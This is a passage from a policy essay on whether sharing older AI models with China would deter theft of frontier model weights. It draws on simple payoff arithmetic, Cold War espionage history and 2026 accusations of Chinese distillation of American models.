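Unlike chips, model weights can be copied by anyone who gains access to them, so a rival that receives the leader's older models can still try to steal the newest one. The temptation depends on the residual value of theft, which is how much more the newest model is worth to the rival than the best model it is already allowed to use.

Call the worth of the frontier model *N*, and the worth of the best model the rival may use, whether its own or a shared one, *B*. If an attempted theft succeeds with probability *q* and costs *K* in money, exposed agents and diplomatic damage, the rival can expect to gain

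*q* × (*N* − *B*) − *K*.

Suppose the frontier model is worth 100 to the rival, its own model 40 and the shared one 60. Theft succeeds 30 percent of the time and costs 15. Without sharing, the residual value is 60 and an attempt gains 3 on average (0.3 × 60 − 15). With sharing, the residual value falls to 40 and an attempt loses 3 on average. In this case, the offer is enough to make theft a bad investment, but the table shows how easily that result can change.

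| Frontier model | Rival's own model | Shared model | Gain from theft without sharing | Gain from theft with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 60 | 3 | −3 |
| 200 | 80 | 100 | 21 | 15 |
| 100 | 70 | 60 | −6 | −6 |

If the frontier rises to 200 and the shared model only to 100, the rival still gains 15 by stealing, despite the offer. This can happen under a fixed lag if AI progress speeds up. If the rival's own model is already worth 70, the shared one changes nothing. A twelve-month lag would make the shared model useless to China today, since China is less than twelve months behind.

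The leader can also protect its weights better. In the first row, theft breaks even at a 25 percent chance of success without sharing (15/60) and at 37.5 percent with it (15/40), so sharing lets the leader deter theft with somewhat weaker security. In the second row, even with sharing, the leader has to get the thief's chance of success below 15 percent.

A thief would gain mostly time, because the leader would hand over the same model once the lag had passed. Stealing it would therefore be worth much less with a three-month lag than with a twelve-month one.

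### If getting caught ends the sharing

The leader could threaten to stop sharing if it caught the rival stealing. The rival would then have to weigh the gain from theft against the value of future deliveries multiplied by the chance of being caught. In the case where theft gains 15 despite the offer, the shared model is worth 20 more than the rival's own, so suppose a year of deliveries is worth 20. If the leader detects half of all attempts, the threat works only if the rival expects that being caught would lose it more than 30, or a year and a half of deliveries.

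The threat to cut off deliveries is weakest against a thief that succeeds. With a twelve-month lag, the leader's deliveries would take a year to catch up with the stolen model, so the thief would lose nothing during that year. A cut-off would do much more harm to a rival whose attempt failed.

Carrying out the threat would also make the next theft more tempting. A rival left with only its own model, worth 80, would gain 21 from another attempt instead of 15. The leader can foresee this, so it may hesitate to punish. A temporary suspension would be easier to carry out, and it would leave the rival with something to lose.

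The two sides would dispute whether a theft had happened and who was responsible. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may never notice, and if it does, it may not be able to prove who did it. A leader that wanted to stop sharing for other reasons could allege a theft. A rival that expects this has less reason not to steal, since it could lose access to the shared models anyway.

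### What an older model cannot replace

A rival may also steal as insurance against a broken promise. Suppose that, in the first example, the rival must decide whether to attempt a theft before it knows if the leader will keep its word. If the chance of that is even, the rival's best model without theft would be worth 50 on average, halfway between its own and the shared one. Attempting a theft would then leave the rival no better or worse off on average. If the leader were any less likely to keep its word, theft would be worthwhile again.

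An older model also reveals little about the leader's current methods. A rival that learns how the leader trains its newest models can use that knowledge to train its own, and the benefit may outlast any single stolen model. Christopher Covino and Oscar Delaney argue in The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* that the most serious risk is the theft of models that American companies have not released, including specialised models for AI research that could help Chinese developers build the next generation. If the leader uses such a model for a year before sharing it, the rival goes without it during the year when it would help most.

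A rival that steals the newest model also learns more about how far ahead the leader is. Released models show only part of this, and a model that is six or twelve months old shows even less. Some people who study AI risk think that a rival will race harder if it can't check its competitor's capability. Suppose two states are evenly matched, but each thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the other is far ahead. If being far behind would be terrible, each will speed up to be safe, then speed up more when it sees the other doing the same. If each could see inside the other's laboratories, both might slow down.

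The contest model supports this view only in part. Suppose the leader is equally likely to be putting in 9 or 49 units of effort. The follower's stakes are 100 in the first case and 200 in the second, because greater effort by the leader makes a decisive advantage more likely. If the follower knew the leader's effort, it would put in 21 units against the weaker leader and 50 against the stronger one. Without that knowledge, it does best with about 32. Good intelligence would therefore lead the follower to reduce its effort if the leader turned out to be weaker than it feared, but to increase it if the leader really was far ahead.

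Stealing a model also gives a state something it can use, including to build better models, whereas counting a rival's warheads gives it only information. This can make the leader race harder. Suppose the leader has a model that automates most AI research, and needs eight months to turn it into something far more powerful. A thief with less computing power would probably need years, but the leader can't rule out that the thief would need only five months, so it hurries. If the rival first has to build the starting model itself, which takes at least a year, the leader has at least 17 months before the rival could have the more powerful model, and can spend much of that time on safety.

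The leader could satisfy the rival's curiosity more safely by letting it test the newest model through a service. But the leader would have difficulty proving that the model is its newest and hasn't been deliberately weakened. Without such proof, a rival that distrusts the leader will still want to examine the newest model directly.

Computing power limits what a thief can do with a stolen model. A state that wants thousands of copies working on research or cyber operations needs large data centres. In the first example, if a shortage of chips halves what the rival gets from every model, the residual value without sharing falls from 60 to 30, and theft loses 6 even without an offer. In a commentary for CEPA, a think tank, Elly Rostoum argues that computing power will probably decide the AI race as Chinese and American models approach parity, and that Huawei can still make only a fraction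 of the advanced chips that American companies can. But finding out what a stolen model can do takes much less computing power than putting it to work. Chip controls therefore reduce the value of theft as a source of labour more than its value as a source of information.

### Soviet espionage during détente

In the 1970s the United States tried something similar to lagged sharing with the Soviet Union. Under détente, President Richard Nixon's policy of easing tensions, the two countries expanded trade and scientific exchanges. Henry Kissinger, who helped design the policy, hoped that trade would make the Soviet economy more interdependent with the rest of the world and so make relations more stable.

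Weiss (1996), in *Duping the Soviets*, describes a review of computer exports that he led for Nixon, who approved its recommendations in March 1974. The United States would let the Soviet Union buy somewhat more powerful computers than before, but would restrict sales of the technology behind them. It would not sell the largest computers, which were useful for designing nuclear weapons and for cryptography.

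Soviet espionage continued alongside the legal trade. In 1981 French intelligence recruited Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel, and gave him the code name Farewell. He supplied about 4,000 documents on the KGB's programme for collecting Western technology. They showed that since 1970 the programme had obtained thousands of documents and sample products and met between two-thirds and three-quarters of its collection requirements. Weiss concluded that the Soviet military and civilian sectors based their research largely on the West's. A US government report, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East*, said that Western countries were "subsidizing the Soviet military buildup".

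The Farewell documents show that legal access to weaker technology does not end espionage, and according to Weiss, the wider contacts of détente gave Soviet collectors new opportunities. The trade may still have affected how much Moscow stole. Moscow had reorganised its collection effort in 1970, before the exchanges began, and nobody knows how much it would have stolen without them.

Even with legal trade, the Soviet Union also still had a great deal to gain by stealing. Its computers were more than a decade behind Western ones, and it had little money for imports. An offer that kept China within six months of the frontier would leave far less to steal. Weiss was not a neutral observer either, since he had long suspected such a programme and later helped to plan the American response to it.

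That response made theft less rewarding. In January 1982 Weiss proposed giving Soviet collectors altered products that would seem genuine but fail later. The CIA adopted the idea, and faulty computer chips and turbines ended up in Soviet equipment. Weiss expected the plan to work even if the Soviets discovered it, because they would then distrust everything they had stolen. A state that stole AI weights would have to consider whether they had been altered too. But if the leader were known to plant altered models, the rival would have more reason to distrust the models the leader shared openly.

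### What East Germany gained by stealing

The best measurement of what a state gains from stolen technology comes from East Germany. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses 189,725 records that the Stasi, the East German secret police, kept of scientific and technical information from its informants in the West.

The design is clearest in the 2017 working paper by Glitz and Meyersson, also titled *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*. The Stasi had tagged each item with keywords, which the economists used to match the items to 16 branches of industry. For each branch, they estimated total factor productivity, the part of output not explained by the amounts of labour and capital, in East and West Germany. They then tested whether East German branches that received more stolen information over three years, relative to their output, narrowed the productivity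 gap with West Germany over the next three. They controlled for patent applications, the initial gap, and fixed differences between branches and years.

More stolen information was associated with faster catching up. An increase of one standard deviation, about 1.4 items per million euros of output, narrowed the productivity gap by 6.9 percentage points on a logarithmic scale. According to ITIF (2022), the published version puts the effect at 7.3 points. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without the espionage, East German productivity as a share of West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. For example, if the actual share had been 40 percent, it would have been about 35 percent without the espionage.

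A correlation like this could arise if the Stasi concentrated on branches that were about to catch up anyway. To check this, Glitz and Meyersson repeated the analysis twice, first using only the variation that came from informants who were already active in 1970, and then using the variation that arose when productive informants stopped reporting. Both estimates were larger than the original, though not significantly so. They also looked for the same effect in 18 other countries that had no access to the stolen information, and found that it wasn't associated with a significantly narrower gap with West Germany in any of them. The evidence is about as good as one can expect for a secret activity, but it comes from only 16 branches in one country.

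Espionage left most of the gap in place. In the working paper's estimates, West German productivity in electronics, the Stasi's main target, was still 416 percent higher than East German productivity in 1989. Without espionage, it would have been 562 percent higher.

Two other findings are more relevant to lagged sharing. Most of the benefit came from a small number of high-quality items, and it was largest in branches that were already close to the West German level. A single stolen frontier model would be a very high-quality item, and China is already close to the frontier. Sharing could increase the benefit further, because engineers who have worked with the leader's recent models could exploit the newest one more easily. In the first example, the offer turned a gain of 3 into a loss of 3. If it also raised the chance of a theft paying off from 30 to 40 percent, the loss would become a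 gain of 1.

Glitz and Meyersson also found that espionage was associated with less research at home, as measured by patent applications. This gives some support to the hope that a state that receives technology will develop less of its own. But patents are an imperfect measure, since a state has an obvious reason not to patent something it has copied. A country may also do less research without trying any less hard to catch up. East Germany used both stolen technology and its own engineers to try to become a world leader in computers.

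The study cannot show whether an offer of older technology would have reduced the theft, because Western countries maintained a trade embargo throughout. But the number of items the Stasi received each year fell from 12,145 in 1971 to 6,740 in 1979, during détente, and then rose to 15,658 in 1988, after the West had tightened its controls. Glitz and Meyersson think East Germany relied more on espionage as the embargo became stricter. This is consistent with legal access replacing some theft, but the totals also depended on how many informants the Stasi recruited and on East Germany's growing investment in microchips.

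The East German evidence has limits, because the country had a planned economy and spying has changed a great deal since 1989. BSE's *The benefits of industrial espionage*, a summary of the research, mentions both limits but suggests that strongly centralised governments such as China's may turn stolen information into productivity in much the same way. AI weights should be easier to use than most of what the Stasi collected, because a state with the right computers can run a stolen model almost at once, whereas a factory manager who received plans for a chip still had to learn how to make it.

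### Chinese companies still want the newest models

Distillation gives more recent evidence of demand for frontier models. It differs from stealing weights because the developer copying a model obtains only that model's answers. It is also common and not in itself illegal.

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and said it shortened development and cut costs. They thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

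The American models the agencies listed were mostly recent. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agencies accused Alibaba of distilling GPT-5 in late 2025, when it was only a few months old, and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of 2026. GPT-5.5 was the best American model in CAISI's comparison that spring. Chinese companies could have used older open-weight models for free, so if the accusations are right, the companies thought the newest models were worth extra trouble and the risk of losing access.

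Older models are still in demand, however. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on distillation, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one paper from February 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model then almost two years old, to train a small model to coordinate AI agents on programming problems. They evidently did not need the latest model for that. Lagged sharing could replace this kind of distillation quite easily.

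The offer would be less effective against distillation of frontier models, because copying answers is much cheaper than stealing weights and can remain well worth doing even when the offer makes an expensive espionage operation pointless. Suppose distillation costs 2 and reliably recovers a quarter of the difference between the frontier model and the best one the company may already use. In the first example, the company gains 13 from distillation without sharing (a quarter of 60, minus 2) and 8 with it.

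Sources disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. These sources are unnamed and on opposite sides of a political argument, and neither side offered a measurement. AsiaOne adds that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

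A company that mainly distils may also find it hard to take the lead. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, claimed that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us" (ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026)). Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University warned more mildly in 2024 that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on more advanced companies. Bessent's "never" is too strong, because a company can combine what it copies from several models with its own research. But if the milder warning is right, distillation has much the same effect a leader would want from lagged sharing, because it keeps the follower close and makes it more dependent.

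China rejects the accusations. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, told the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited Chinese progress to technological self-reliance. The commerce ministry responded in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It called distillation a neutral technique that companies worldwide use, and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. It accused Washington of trying to keep a monopoly on computing power and data, and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies on these grounds. It said China was willing to discuss AI on equal terms.

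The reply has some force. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models. According to CEPA, more than 20 companies, including Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft, signed a letter asking policymakers not to confuse distillation with unlawful misappropriation. But the two kinds of borrowing are not equivalent, because Chinese companies publish those weights for others to use, whereas the American companies in the advisory forbid the copying.

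The disagreement would make a conditional sharing agreement hard to write. If distillation counted as theft, Washington could almost immediately find a reason to stop deliveries, and Beijing would have to police its most successful AI companies to prevent that. If it did not, the cheapest way to copy the newest models would stay open. When American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026, the regulators defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.
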